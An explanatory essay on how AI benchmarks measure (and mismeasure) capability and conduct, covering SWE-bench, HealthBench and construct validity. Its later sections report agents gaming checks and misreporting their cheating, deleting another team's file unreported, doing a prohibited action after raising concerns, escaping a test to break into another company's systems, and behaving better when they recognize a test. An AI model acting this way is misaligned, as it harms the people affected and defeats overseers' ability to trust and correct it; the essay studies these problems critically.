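*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one. A model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets full marks, so anyone relying on the score would conclude that it can reason.

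Someone also has to decide which evaluation scores matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for judging whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as biology. Those levels affect which safeguards the company applies, so changing the questions or the cutoff could alter the conditions of a release.

Suites also influence training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites work that uses scoring rubrics as rewards. When the reward and the test use similar checks, learning a flaw they share raises the model's test score instead of lowering it. Similarly, a detector that learns an annotator's omissions passes a test that contains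 the same omissions.

### Unit tests for "the bug is fixed"

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the bug. A fix counts as correct if it passes two sets of tests that the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the change did not break anything else.

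The tests in SWE-bench seem much closer to a real specification than a box around a pedestrian, since a computer can run them and get a definite answer. But each project's developers wrote the tests to check their own repair, not every possible repair. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. AI developers then began quoting Verified scores when they released models.

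OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

Some tests are too narrow. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests are too broad. One bug report describes a single fault in a root-finding function, but the tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

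About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved all the problems except these would score roughly 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less memorization.

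The tests can also be too lenient. Suppose a program crashes on file names that contain spaces, and the only test uses a name with one space. A repair that handles just the first space passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes software that finds such gaps by writing plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests that reject them. The paper calls the original tests necessary but insufficient for correctness. OpenAI's audit, however, suggests that the tests for many of the harder problems reject some correct repairs.

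Sometimes a bug report is too vague to establish whether a repair is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined suspicious repairs that had passed all the developers' tests and found this to be true of a large proportion of them. The annotators who had to label a car in the middle of a lane change similarly had no way to tell which label was correct.

### Rubrics for "a good answer"

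HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, relies on doctors' judgments to score medical advice, because no program can run the advice to see whether it works. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations and wrote rubrics for scoring the replies. Each rubric lists what a reply should or shouldn't contain and assigns points to each item. A language model does the grading.

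The points in a rubric matter as much as the criteria. This made-up rubric is for answers to a parent whose child has a high fever and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get emergency care now | 10 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to give fever medicine safely | 4 | Yes | No |
| Asks the child's age | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | Yes | No |
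| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | No |
| Score | 23 | 13 (57%) | 10 (43%) |

Reply A scores higher, although any doctor would prefer reply B. Subtracting 10 points from any reply that leaves out emergency care would fix this by cutting reply A to 3 points. A rubric at least makes it possible to notice such problems, which are then easy to fix, but with 5,000 conversations, some bad weightings probably remain.

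Averaging over conversations can also hide dangerous replies, just as average precision can hide a detector's failure to detect nearby pedestrians. The same survey reports that models' HealthBench scores fall by a third in the worst case, and that the models remain unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

The grader can also introduce errors. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots' social behavior, the grading model's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled rubric items, which was as often as the annotators agreed with each other. At that rate, a ten-item rubric would have about one disputed verdict per reply. Random errors average out over thousands of replies, but a grader that consistently scores long answers too highly would inflate the score of every long-winded model, and training against it would produce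 more such models.

### Tests of conduct

Other suites test whether a model behaves acceptably, and some are meant to check it against the behavior policies that AI companies publish. The security company Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks of this and related kinds. They measure, for example, how often a model complies with requests for help with chemical weapons, flatters its user (sycophancy) or manipulates people (dark patterns). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes a test of deception.

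Deciding whether a model's behavior is acceptable is harder than deciding whether a bug is gone. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) measures effects on people's well-being, learning and autonomy. Nineteen outside experts checked whether sampled conversations tested what they were supposed to test, then gave their own verdicts. Where several experts rated the same conversations, they agreed least about "scaffolded learning", meaning help that supports a learner without taking over. Agreement between people and the automated grader varied across criteria in much the same way. A better grader may therefore not help much with scaffolded learning, because the experts themselves apply that criterion differently.

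### Do suites measure what they name?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts apply it to 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for concepts like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their questions from whatever was conveniently available, which can distort the results. For example, a school competition that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on its questions doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty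 to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence of their validity.

The review leaves out many benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024. Its categories also required judgment, and two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. But it is easy to identify when a benchmark comes with no argument for its validity, and this was true of nearly half the benchmarks reviewed.

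Researchers can also use models' scores to test a benchmark's validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks of something else. This check helps to expose a mislabeled benchmark, but it can't expose an omission that all the benchmarks share.

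Even a valid test can measure the wrong aspect of performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

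Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters, because someone who uses a model to process invoices needs it to be right every time. SMIRK's requirement on five-frame sequences served a similar purpose.

The exam is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often models get easy questions wrong in ordinary use. A seed question was kept only if at least one of five models had failed it during selection and a failure would look absurd.

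### Passing the test and missing the point

A car that never moves satisfies a rule against collisions. Language model agents, which carry out tasks with real software, find similar solutions by themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

In an example from Gray Swan's tests, someone asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, and finishes without reporting it. A check that measures free space would record a success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, puts agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these figures, among others:

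| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom are far too large to be due to chance. The differences near the top are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. How reassuring that average is depends on how often the agent's users are in a situation like that one.

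A low rate of cheating does not imply good conduct in other respects. Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Models sometimes cheat even when they understand what people want. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. All five models it tested cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, cheating in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Decoder describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol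 raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

How much an agent cheats also depends on what people tell it about the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves. Read literally, the instruction makes the tests the specification, and the agents may have read it that way. A programmer who got the same instruction from an employer would usually understand that the program also has to work.

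To detect cheating, a grader needs some understanding of the intent that the original check left out. Efroni avoids relying on a grader's judgment by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can record when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted loopholes but gives little information about others. Loopholes in training matter even more. In August 2026, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

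### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize the standard emissions test and run cleanly only during it, so the measurements were accurate but didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road. A language model can learn to behave similarly without anyone programming it to, because its training data includes text about benchmarks and may include many test-like tasks. GPT-5.2, working on one of the SWE-bench problems, wrote in its reasoning: "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

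In that case the remark was a harmless and correct guess. In a test of conduct, recognition can undermine the result. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognizes, a its rate of misbehavior when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. The suite then measures

r·a + (1 − r)·b

If a model recognizes 80% of tests as tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, its measured rate of misbehavior is 1%. With real users, if it never mistakes them for testers, the rate is 5%. Running the suite 100 times as often would only give a more precise estimate of the 1%. The 3/n rule, which puts an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, doesn't help either, because such tests aren't a random sample of real use.

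A suite can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes a situation for an exercise may break rules that it would respect if it thought the consequences were real. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers. This was a real break-in, whether or not the agents thought it was part of an exercise.

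Developers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, but finding none proves little. AISI found that neither reading the reasoning nor asking the model afterwards revealed all the cheating. A better remedy is to build tests from records of real use, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Until someone has measured r, a low rate of misbehavior in tests is weaker evidence about a capable model than about one that cannot tell tests from real use.

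### What driving has and language models lack

General chatbots usually have no equivalent of a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate. People ask chatbots about tax law, chest pain and their marriages in dozens of languages. HealthBench's seven themes describe what the test covers, not which questions the model will or should answer. Without a stated domain for the model, nobody can calculate what share of that domain a suite represents.

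There are also no exposure statistics for language models comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, 121 of them rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no matching count of tasks that went well. If agents had completed 10 million tasks in that time, the rate of reported misbehavior would be 1,000 times as high as if they had completed 10 billion. AI companies could publish such a count from their logs. They would still miss much of the harm, because a car crash is obvious, but someone who follows bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad.

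Driving simulators can rely on physics, and engineers can check on a track whether a real car stops in the same distance as the simulated one. In a simulated conversation, another language model often plays the user, and no equation describes how a frightened parent would reply. Coding evaluations are an exception because they can run the same programs that people use at work, which makes them more realistic than a rendered street.

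Language model suites cost little to run and update. A car company can't drive hundreds of millions of miles to test each new version of its software, but an AI developer can rerun every test on every version. The developer can also replace questions once models have seen them or solved them all. Google launched Humanity's First Exam with a three-week contest that offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), software generates whole benchmarks, people check the answers, and two reviewers judge a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark.

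After a benchmark is renewed, scores on the old and new questions may not be comparable, as with ImageNet's rebuilt test set. Reviewers who use a model to help check generated answers, as they did for these benchmarks, may also repeat some of its mistakes.

### The case for suites

Despite these faults, suites may be the best statement of intent that developers have. A sentence such as "the assistant should be helpful without causing harm" does not commit developers to any particular behavior. A suite of 5,000 conversations with rubrics spells out what is expected in each one, and a doctor who disagrees can point to the specific line. Similarly, a statute often becomes clear only once judges have applied it to actual disputes.

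This also makes suites correctable. OpenAI's engineers could point to the code to show that a test required the name `get_annotation`. If experts had instead read and graded each repair, the same unfairness might have gone unnoticed for years. A developer who abandoned suites would still have to decide whether a new model was good enough to release, and would probably rely on a few demonstrations and a general impression.

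The argument is strongest for suites that outsiders can read. But public questions end up in training data, which is what ruined SWE-bench Verified, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private. Its readers then have to trust that an agent marked as cheating really cheated. Humanity's First Exam compromises by publishing about a fifth of its questions. Developers of private suites could also publish questions when they replace them, which would let critics examine the old standard in time to influence the next one.
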